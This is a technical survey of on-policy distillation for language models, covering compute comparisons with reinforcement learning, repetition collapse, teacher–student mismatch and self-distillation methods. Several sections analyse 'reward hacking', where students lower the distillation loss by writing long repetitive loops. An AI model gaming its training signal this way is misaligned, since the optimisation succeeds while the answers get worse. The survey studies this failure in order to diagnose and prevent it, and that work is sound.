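The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from teachers' written answers. Both runs used only mathematics and coding questions. The Qwen team distilled its smaller models from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, training them to match the teacher's full next-token distribution instead of scoring only the sampled tokens.

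| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every benchmark and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. The comparison gives only each method's final score, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning had levelled off long before it used all 17,920 hours. These scores date from 2025, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging what current models can do.

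The Qwen team also concluded that distillation had widened the range of problems the model could solve. The model's pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged. Each test has thirty questions, so each gain is one more solved problem. That is very little evidence, though it is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found when they compared distillation with outcome rewards.

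The 1,800 hours do not include the teachers' own training, which involved reinforcement learning. For the 235-billion-parameter model, 170 steps of reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Qwen could spread the compute for the teachers over the six smaller models it trained by distillation, and it would have trained the large models anyway. Leaving out the teachers' training is therefore reasonable for Qwen, but not for a developer who has no suitable teacher.

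### The Thinking Machines replication

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tested whether a simpler setup could achieve a similar saving. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by another model, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts with four answers each, then raised the score to 70%.

The teacher in this experiment was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although Thinking Machines calculated the compute required as if it had used the larger model. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, and Qwen had produced it by distilling a larger teacher. The student was therefore learning from a very closely related model, which later experiments suggest is a considerable advantage.

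Thinking Machines reported that distillation saved 9 to 30 times the compute. The comparison is with more supervised training, not with reinforcement learning. Extending the trend from the first 400,000 prompts, it estimated that supervised training would reach 70% at about 2 million. It then counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation:

| Training after the first 400,000 prompts | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs |
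|---|---|---|
| More supervised training (estimated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Distillation used 1.66 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total. If the teacher's written solutions already exist, supervised training needs only the student's compute, 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is about 9 times as much as distillation. If the teacher still has to write them, supervised training needs 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 30 times as much. Thinking Machines estimates that the first ratio rises to about 18 when measured in GPU-hours, because GPUs can score existing text in parallel.

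Both routes also need the first 400,000 prompts, and including that compute on each side reduces the savings to roughly 3.4 and 4.4 times. These savings are still substantial, but they depend on an extrapolation to five times as much data. The replication did not directly measure the saving over reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines relied on Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which it judged comparable to the compute used by the extended supervised run.

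### Distilling a model back into its own base

Thinking Machines then compared the two methods more directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on a mathematics dataset, using a rank-128 LoRA adapter. The resulting model was the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both models started from the same weights, so the teacher had no advantage in size or pretraining.

Distillation recovered the teacher's AIME 2024 score, which reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach, in fewer than 10 steps, and reverse KL fell nearly to zero. Thinking Machines estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Fewer steps account for a factor of 7 to 10, and most of the rest comes from shorter answers and smaller batches. Reinforcement learning needs complete answers, whereas distillation can learn from just the beginning of an answer. Distillation also needs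 fewer answers per batch because each one provides more information.

Distillation had a large advantage in this test because reinforcement learning had already found the behaviour that the student copied. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search through strategies, in which the model tries variations and keeps those that succeed. On this view, distillation skips the intermediate strategies and teaches the student only the final one. The test therefore shows that a model can copy a known strategy much faster than it can find one, but the total compute used to produce the student includes the search.

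A related experiment used only one training prompt, a calculus problem about the limit of √x · (∛(x+1) − ∛(x−1)) as x grows. Over 20 steps, the student wrote 5,120 answers to it and roughly matched the teacher's AIME 2024 score. Outcome rewards on a single problem can lead a model to memorize the answer, which here is 0. Scoring every token instead gives the student the teacher's preferences throughout thousands of different solution attempts. The student probably learned general habits of reasoning, since one limit problem covers little of the mathematics on AIME. Thinking Machines also cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning succeeded with one training example, so learning from a single prompt doesn't require dense feedback.

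### Counting the cost of the teacher

The newest cost comparison, from November 2026, includes the cost of the teacher. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) repeated the matched design with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 172 difficult programming problems, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit.

| Training | Tokens used in training | GPU-hours | Average score |
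|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, early checkpoint | 41.7 million | not reported | 10.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, full run | 747 million | about 1,243 | 14.65 |
| Distillation from the full run | 35.3 million | about 57 | 14.03 |

With a similar number of tokens, distillation gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. Two further distillation runs scored 13.61 and 13.00, so the result was fairly stable. A developer who already has the teacher can recover most of the teacher's gain with about 5% of the GPU-hours. If the developer has to train the teacher first, the process uses about 1,300 GPU-hours and produces a student slightly weaker than the teacher.

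Some of that gain did not require a better teacher. In a control run, Ma used a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher and sharpened its probabilities, giving more weight to its most likely tokens. The student gained 1.77 points, about a quarter of the gain in the best distillation run. This resembles the improvement from random rewards, which also came from better use of skills the model already had.

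In other work from 2026, the compute reported for distillation depends heavily on whether it includes training the teacher. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) reports 1,217 GPU-hours for training a teacher with GRPO and then distilling it into a small agent, with the teacher accounting for about 96% of that. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports between 16 and 37 GPU-hours for training the student, excluding the teacher's reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that more reinforcement learning for the teacher helped the student until the teacher's own accuracy levelled off, so the compute used to train the teacher contributes directly to the student's result.

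Distillation saves compute by needing fewer updates and, in some runs, by leading to shorter answers. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that a single update takes about the same amount of compute in both methods when the teacher is only slightly larger than the student, since each needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

### When an existing teacher will do

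A ready-made teacher makes the search unnecessary, but it has to suit the student. Ma also distilled from two models that scored 34.99 and 30.42 on the same programming problems, more than twice the score of the student's own reinforcement-trained version. Distilling from either model lowered the student's score from 7.10 to below 4. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 47.4% to 55.2% with its own reinforcement-trained version as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that scored 77.4%.

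In both cases, the better teacher gave the student's reasoning a higher average probability before training. This may not fully explain the results, because both successful teachers were descended from their students, and the mathematics teacher had already been trained on the same problems. Being related to the student did not guarantee success. When Ma used the successful programming teacher on a version of the student that had first been trained on another model's solutions, the average score fell by 1.28 points, which could be noise, but the average of each problem's best score in five attempts fell clearly, by 8.78 points.

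Qwen's larger teachers did work, perhaps because its students had first learned from teachers' written answers. Ma tried similar preparation with the stronger of the two outside teachers, but distillation then added an average of only 0.84 points, well within the margin of error.

With this poorly matched teacher, one version of per-token scoring raised the share of attempts that hit the reasoning limit from 26.7% to 73.8%. When Ma combined the teacher's scores into one number per answer, the share stayed at 26.7%. The two runs' average scores were similar, at 7.31 and 7.05, and slightly below the starting model's. These were small tests with one attempt per problem, and the second run had one fewer update. They suggest that feedback from the same source can do more damage when it is dense.

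Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, found a method for poorly matched pairs that takes less compute. The student wrote all its answers before training, the teacher scored them once, and every training step reused that data. The advantages still changed at each step because the student's probabilities changed. This method did better than generating new answers for 14 of 17 student–teacher pairs and was up to 11.4 times faster. New answers helped only when the two models' most likely tokens already overlapped heavily. Dense scoring of text the student wrote before training therefore provides much of the benefit, and continually replacing that text can make the result worse.

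### What "unhackable" assumes

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, because "low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior" from the teacher's point of view. The claim has a sound basis, because a reverse KL of zero guarantees that the student has not found a trick the teacher would never use, while a high score from a reward model does not.

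The guarantee depends on the quality of the teacher, because a student that copies a teacher perfectly also copies its errors, including any habits the teacher learned by exploiting its own reward. The teacher's scores also have to be reliable on text the student wrote, which may be unlike anything the teacher would produce. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's text gets longer. Similarly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models became unreliable as the policy moved away from its starting point.

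Even with a better teacher, getting closer to it can temporarily make the student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this with three possible actions:

| Action | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Effect of the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | more likely |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | less likely |
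| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | more likely |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325, and the student's is 0.275. The student uses B far more often than the teacher, so the update takes probability from B. Most of it goes to C, which the student already uses often, and little goes to A. For a small step of size η, the probabilities of A, B and C change by about +0.13η, −0.64η and +0.51η, so the student's average reward falls by about 0.19η. If training continued until the two models matched, the student's average reward would reach 0.325. But real runs stop before that, and a small student may never match its teacher.

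Jia and colleagues describe one of their training runs as reward hacking. They used reverse KL for tokens with zero or negative advantages, and the student's entropy first jumped and then fell to nearly zero. Its reasoning became much worse even though most tokens now had positive advantages. This is weaker evidence against Thinking Machines' claim than it appears, because the loss in this run covered only the tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability, and a student can do well on that loss while the full reverse KL remains high.

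Repetition is a problem even for the full measure, because training ends before the student matches the teacher exactly. Once the student has written the same line several times, both models assign a high probability to repeating it, so the repeated tokens receive almost no penalty. Ma found that the gap between teacher and student was much smaller on repeated lines than on new reasoning. A long loop can therefore lower the average penalty per token, even if the teacher would rarely have started it.

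## When teacher scoring ends in repetition: Qwen3-4B training Qwen3-1.7B-Base

One of the training runs in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, by Cui and colleagues, failed because the penalty on repeated lines was low. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, scored the answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and after 100 rounds of training almost every answer ran to the length limit. The teacher rarely writes such answers. Other researchers have explained failed distillation runs differently, partly because they studied different failures.

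### Reverse KL as a reward

The reverse KL between student S and teacher T splits into two sums:

reverse KL = Σⱼ S(j) · ln S(j) − Σⱼ S(j) · ln T(j)

The first sum is the student's entropy with a minus sign, and the second is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's choices. Minimizing reverse KL therefore means maximizing

average of ln T + entropy of the student

This is reinforcement learning with ln T as the reward for each token, plus an entropy bonus for varied choices. In the earlier example, the teacher gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Both continuations get the same reward, ln 0.5 or −0.69, so the reward does not favour the one the student rarely picks. Only the entropy bonus does, because entropy would rise from 0.10 to 0.69 if the student returned to an even split.

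Cui and colleagues conclude that the teacher acts as a reward model, so it can write well and still be a poor judge of the student's text.

### Success and collapse side by side

They compared the collapsed run with a successful one, in which the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model further trained with reinforcement learning. In each round, the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems. The measurements below come from the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026.

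| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
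| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy could rise in the collapsed run because a model can answer a question before it starts to loop. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a response from its own experiments that reached the right answer and then repeated the same check 972 times.

The two runs used different students, training problems and length limits as well as different teachers, so the table does not show that the teacher caused the difference in results. The scores each teacher gave its student's answers are better evidence.

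### Why the loss looked normal

The loss and the average advantage settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one. The teacher penalizes repeated lines so little that a student can lower the loss by filling its answers with them.

Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. With JustRL as the teacher, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, answers in the top groups were almost never correct and included the longest and most repetitive ones. One high-scoring answer, to a problem about walking to a coffee shop, repeated "T 10" more than 2,000 times. The larger teachers Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored answers in a similar way.

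A looping answer can rank above an honest attempt here. As an invented example, suppose the honest attempt has 1,000 tokens with an average advantage of −0.3. The looping answer has 100 strange tokens at −2, followed by 7,900 repeated ones at almost zero, so its average is about −0.025. When most advantages are negative, training lowers the probability of most tokens, and those with the smallest penalties become more likely relative to the rest.

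The student did learn these preferences. In the collapsed run, training widened the gap in negative log-probability between the bottom and top tenths of the original answers by about 26, compared with 0.07 in the successful run. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking because the optimization succeeded while the answers got worse, as happened with the learned reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The result counts against Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is "unhackable".

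### No newly solvable problems

Viewing the teacher as a scorer also suggests that even successful distillation should mainly make the student's existing solutions more frequent. Cui and colleagues tested this with two teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, both produced by reinforcement learning on the student. They sampled 256 answers from each model for each of 90 AIME problems. Among the problems the student could already solve, distillation raised the success rate on 90.6% with JustRL as the teacher and on 84.4% with DeepScaleR.

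Across the two teachers, there were ten cases in which only the trained student had solved a problem. Cui and colleagues drew 768 more answers from the original student for each of these problems and read the solutions. In seven cases, the original student solved the problem in at least one of the extra answers. In two others, the automatic checker had missed a valid solution by the original student, and in the last one the trained student had reached the right number through an invalid derivation. After these checks, there were no problems that only the trained student had validly solved.

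The original student could solve 73 problems, and the two trained students could solve 65 and 63. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that these totals exaggerate the difference, because only the original student got extra attempts. The audit is therefore good evidence that these two runs added no solvable problems, but not that they lost eight or ten. It also casts doubt on the Qwen team's report that distillation widened the range of solvable problems.

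### Masking and warm-up

If the collapse comes from reinforcing bad answers, removing those answers from training should prevent it. Cui and colleagues kept the teacher, student and data the same but set the loss to zero on every answer that reached the length limit. The masked run began like the original but recovered as the long answers accumulated. Average accuracy on AMC 2023 and the three AIME tests rose from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to the loss.

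The gain was 2.58 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher but only 0.51 with Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell on two of the four tests. Masking by length also misses loops that stop early. One of the answers the teacher scored highest repeated a meaningless string for 6,465 tokens and ended before the 8,192-token limit.

The other remedy was to start from a student already trained on the teacher's written answers. This run never collapsed and reached 16.38%. Part of its advantage may come from a better starting model, but Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* that such a warm-up can help even when it barely changes accuracy at first. For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 students, distillation after enough supervised training gave higher pass@k, for k up to 32, than supervised training alone.

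However, a warm-up does not always work. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 33,000 written solutions before distillation, but the runs still ended in repetition. Even in the stable early phase, about half of the smaller student's training answers hit the length limit. Supervised training probably protects a student only if it removes most of the answers the teacher would wrongly favour.

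### How repetition feeds itself

Luo and colleagues saw accuracy rise at first in all three of their student–teacher pairs. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all answers began to reach the length limit, the share with severe repetition went from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy dropped. They counted a long answer as repetitive if compression software could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold.

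Repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout training, but they were too rare to matter at first. After the change, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantages were four to nine times as large as those of other tokens. They therefore accounted for 63% to 79% of the total advantage. If they had made up 1% of tokens, their share would have been 4% to 8%. Each update that makes repetition more common gives it more weight in the next update, which explains why the change was so abrupt.

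Luo and colleagues' remedy combines a KL penalty toward the starting model with a written solution for every prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, distillation alone averaged 28.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the penalty raised this to 29.7%, and adding the solutions as well raised it to 35.7%. Supervised training on the full set of solutions reached 31.9% without distillation, so the solutions probably account for much of the gain.

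A teacher's real bias toward length can also produce long answers. In experiments by He and colleagues, the teacher could reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while the students could write at most 32,000 during training. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that end the reasoning or the answer, so the students learned not to stop. Ignoring the scores on those tokens helped for a while, but the share of cut-off answers later rose sharply. A KL penalty toward the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.5, brought that share down to nearly zero. Cui and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.001, which may be why their penalty did not prevent the collapse. A bias toward length cannot explain their result, though, because Qwen3-4B's own answers averaged only 3,090 tokens.

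### Teachers that do not suit the student

Li, Zuo and colleagues had already reported the failure with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). They attributed it to a mismatch in "thinking patterns", which they measure by counting how many tokens appear in both models' lists of the 16 most likely next tokens. When they replaced Qwen3-4B with a similarly accurate teacher, made by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the overlap was higher from the start and the student ended up more accurate. The overlap in the two runs later became similar, but the difference in accuracy remained.

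A compatible teacher can still be useless if it has nothing new to teach. Li and colleagues showed this by reversing the JustRL experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and its predecessor as the teacher. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the predecessor's family reduced the student's performance to about the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student.

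The 7-billion-parameter model also failed to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, which JustRL had taught successfully. Training stalled without the loops that Cui and colleagues studied. The failing teacher would score a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL, so poor judgment of answers does not explain the failure. Li and colleagues suspected that the failing teacher's corrections at different tokens cancelled out.

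Hong and colleagues turned this suspicion into something measurable by splitting the size of an update into three factors:

squared length of the average gradient = disagreement × responsiveness × coherence

Disagreement is the size of the changes that the teacher's scores imply, and responsiveness is how strongly the student's weights react to them. Coherence is 1 if every token pushes the weights in the same direction and 0 if the pushes cancel. The healthy and stalled runs differed in coherence and in how the student's responsiveness developed during training. Teachers trained by reinforcement learning made their strongest corrections more often on sentence openings and decisions about how to proceed, while larger teachers made theirs more often on digits and technical content.

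### Scores on text the teacher would not write

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, attribute unstable runs to the quality of the teacher's scores. They distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that most sampled tokens had negative advantages, so the few positive ones, many of them filler words, had a large influence. The teacher also still gave high probability to the student's next tokens after the student had started repeating "wait" or had continued reasoning after finding the answer.

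Some low scores came from differences in tokenization, not in meaning. Two models can split the same text into different tokens, for example in the marker that opens the reasoning. The teacher then gives a low probability to a piece it would never produce, even though both models are writing the same marker. He and colleagues avoid this by using the teacher's score only where both models have a token covering exactly the same characters.

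Fu and colleagues instead compare the two models over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, rescaling each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to one. This top-K matching raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 41.7%. But ignoring the mismatched special tokens had already raised the ordinary method to 40.7%, and most of that increase came from five more correct answers on one AIME test. A comparison on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem is more informative. When the student avoided very unlikely tokens while writing, top-K matching scored 23.6% and ordinary distillation 21.6%. Without that restriction, top-K matching scored 17.7%, worse than ordinary distillation at 20.4%.

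In tests by Li and colleagues, however, scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens. Their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was trained directly from the student model, so the two models' predictions may have differed too little for the extra comparisons to matter.

Both groups found that the teacher's guidance gets less reliable later in an answer. Li and colleagues let the teacher take over long student answers at different points. The teacher improved accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens but by only 2 after 16,000. This test used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone wrong by then. In training, answer limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best, and runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable late in training. The instability began at the ends of answers and spread toward their beginnings.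 Entropy rose sharply, so this breakdown was different from repetitive loops, which have low entropy. Cui and colleagues trained the same pair with a limit of 16,384 tokens without a collapse, which suggests that long answers alone are not enough to cause one.

### Scoring one token or everything after it

A possible response to loops is to hold each token responsible for what follows. Fu and colleagues analysed this choice. With Aₜ for a token's advantage, dₜ for the direction that makes the token more likely, and N tokens in the answer, the two updates are

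token-level: Σₜ Aₜ · dₜ

sequence-level: Σₜ (Aₜ + Aₜ₊₁ + … + A_N) · dₜ

The token-level update is the zero-discount version that Thinking Machines uses. It is biased because it leaves out the later terms.

The token-level update is biased, but it has less random error than the sequence-level update. Suppose no advantage is larger than a in size and no direction is longer than b. The token-level update adds up N terms, so its length is at most N · a · b and its variance is at most N² · a² · b². In the sequence-level update, up to N advantages multiply each of the N directions, which raises the limits to N² · a · b and N⁴ · a² · b². Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 therefore multiplies the variance limit by 100 for the token-level update and by 10,000 for the sequence-level update. These limits are worst cases, and the real variance may grow much more slowly.

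Fu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a network with about 4,000 parameters learned to move a point along a line. The point moved toward its target with token-level updates but often drifted elsewhere with sequence-level updates, whose variance stayed at least ten times higher in several runs. This supports Thinking Machines' choice of a zero discount, although moving a point is far simpler than writing a proof.

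Sequence-level scoring might not prevent loops either. In the invented example above, the honest attempt has a total penalty of 300, while the looping answer has only 200 because its thousands of repeated tokens add almost no penalty.

### A few very large penalties

A single token can also destabilize distillation. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.000001, the advantage is ln(0.000001/0.1) = −11.5. In a batch where typical advantages are around 0.1 in size, that one token counts as much as 115 others.

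Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization*, observed the effect in models that work with images and text. The size of the gradient spiked around the fifteenth training step. To prevent this, they subtract the batch average from every advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation, so an extreme value shrinks the whole update. This removed the spikes and raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student from 53.9 to 54.5, with similarly small gains for two smaller students.

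Ordinary distillation had already improved all three students, so the spikes did not ruin training. Dividing by the standard deviation also leaves the extreme token just as dominant relative to the others. Subtracting the average could encourage repetition, because a repeated token with an advantage of −0.01 becomes positive if the average is −0.2. Hao and colleagues did not measure repetition, so it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

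### Losing the teacher's uncertainty

A student can avoid all of these breakdowns and still become narrower than its teacher. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured how often each model was undecided about its next token, meaning an entropy of at least 1.0. The teacher was undecided on 18.5% of its tokens, and the student on only 6.8%. Each model wrote its own answers for this measurement, so part of the gap may come from differences in the text.

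They blame reverse KL, which penalizes a student very little for dropping one of several good continuations. Their method, EOPD, adds forward KL at positions where the teacher is uncertain:

loss = reverse-KL loss + forward KL, if the teacher's entropy is above 0.8

loss = reverse-KL loss, otherwise

The second term applies to between 15% and 20% of tokens. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@8 by 1.37 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.39 for the one with 1.7 billion and 5.05 for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy on single answers rose by 1 to 2 points.

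A general entropy bonus kept the student's overall entropy about as high but gave lower accuracy on most tests. It made the student less certain without making it uncertain about the same things as the teacher. Choosing the positions carefully may matter less, because applying forward KL at every position did nearly as well in their tests. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's finding that the direction of the KL largely determines how concentrated a student's distribution becomes.

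### Which explanations can hold together

Mismatch and biased scoring are compatible explanations of the Qwen3-4B collapse. A student whose habits differ from the teacher's writes text that the teacher would not, and the teacher is more likely to score such text wrongly. The warm-up fits either explanation because it changes the student's habits and also removes most of the bad answers. Masking is a sharper test because it stopped the collapse while leaving the original mismatch in place. Reinforcement of the long answers must therefore be a necessary part of the cause.

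A badly matched pair does not always collapse. Jin and colleagues used the same student as Cui and colleagues and one of the same teachers, Qwen3-8B, but trained on different problems. With ordinary distillation, their student reached 39.1% on AMC 2023, compared with 28.3% for Cui and colleagues. The scores are only roughly comparable because the evaluation settings differed, but the training problems and settings clearly matter too.

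Extreme penalties and loops are competing explanations, at least for this run. Extreme penalties should produce visible spikes, but Cui and colleagues recorded smooth curves. Cancelling corrections would explain why a student barely changes, but not why it rapidly gets worse. Lost uncertainty can accompany any of the other problems or appear in a run that otherwise succeeds.

Density probably made the collapse worse, because thousands of harmless-looking token scores can outweigh the few that mark the start of a loop. Ma's small test, which combined a poorly matched teacher's scores into one number per answer, also suggests this. But JustRL's scores were just as dense and did not cause repetition, so density was harmful only when the teacher favoured the wrong answers.

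## A model as its own teacher: self-distillation with the answer or feedback in view

A good teacher for distillation resembles the student but has information the student lacks. A model can be its own teacher if it is given extra information, such as a solution to the problem or the error message from a failed program. Researchers call this privileged information because the student has to answer without it. In January 2026, two groups independently published methods that use this idea, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) and self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Both matched or beat GRPO on several tasks while generating far fewer tokens. Later experiments found that a teacher given the solution can train a model to stop checking its own work.

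### OPSD: the teacher reads the solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems with reference solutions. The model, as student, sees only the problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens. The same model, as teacher, then receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's answer. The teacher generates no text. In a single pass, it computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

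The teacher keeps the weights the model had before training, which made the runs more stable. The loss is forward KL over the whole vocabulary. With Qwen3-1.7B, forward KL raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while reverse KL reached only 37.5%. By step 100, accuracy had fallen to 41.1% with forward KL and 35.0% with reverse KL.

Forward KL at each position is a sum over about 150,000 vocabulary entries, a few of which can dominate. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between teacher and student averaged 0.85 at style words such as "maybe", "so" and "wait", but 0.14 at mathematical words. Training on the plain sum would therefore teach mostly style. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues cap the contribution of each vocabulary entry, which prevented a collapse in accuracy in their test with Qwen3-1.7B.

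They compared OPSD with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on up to 30,000 problems. The scores below are averages over three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
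| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

OPSD's best scores come from choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test. After a fixed 100 steps, it scored slightly below GRPO's best on the two larger models, so it has a clear advantage only on the smallest. Zhao and colleagues warn that training for more than 100 steps can end in collapse.

OPSD saves far more tokens than compute. GRPO generated eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, while OPSD generated one of up to 1,024, so GRPO's total token limit per problem was 125 times higher. But OPSD also has to run the teacher over every answer. Robert and Qader cite a measurement with Qwen3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, where an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 at an equal budget. OPSD therefore saves compute only because its answers are shorter and it needs fewer steps.

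The choice of problems also favoured OPSD. Within 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches contained no differences in reward, so the model learned nothing from them. A GRPO variant that replaces groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, would have been a stronger baseline.

### SDPO: the teacher reads the feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, which does not need reference solutions. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and the environment returns feedback such as a runtime error or a failed test. The teacher is the same model, prompted with the question, a correct attempt from the same group if there is one, and the feedback on the failed attempt. Given this prompt, the model rescores its original answer.

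In one example, the task was to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B wrote code that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The feedback didn't specify which tokens were wrong, but when the model rescored its answer with the feedback in the prompt, it gave a lower probability to the part that made the range include n and left most other tokens about as likely as before.

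Hübotter and colleagues derive the method with reverse KL, but for stability they train with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with a mixture of the two. They compute it over the student's 100 most likely tokens, with one extra term for all other tokens.

SDPO's teacher can improve during training. In one version, its weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, and in another, the current teacher is blended with the initial one. The best accuracy within 90 steps was 49.3% with the moving average, 50.6% with the blend and 48.8% with a frozen teacher. When the teacher used the student's current weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Updating the teacher slowly helped a little compared with freezing it, but keeping it from following the student too closely mattered much more.

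On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also gave both methods five hours on the same four GPUs to train two models on four science subjects and tool use. These tasks returned only a score, so SDPO gave the teacher a correct attempt instead of written feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% with equal compute, since the five hours included the teacher's computation.

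Most of that lead came from one case. With Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Over the other nine pairs of model and task, SDPO averaged only about one point higher than GRPO, and it scored lower in three. The method also depends on how well a model can use feedback. SDPO helped larger Qwen3 models more than small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

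Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the signal's density from that of its source. They averaged all of SDPO's token advantages into a single number per answer, which made the signal as sparse as GRPO's. This version still clearly beat GRPO on the programming problems, so some of the gain came from the content of the feedback. Density also helped, since giving each token its own score improved the result further, and scoring 100 possible tokens at each position worked best.

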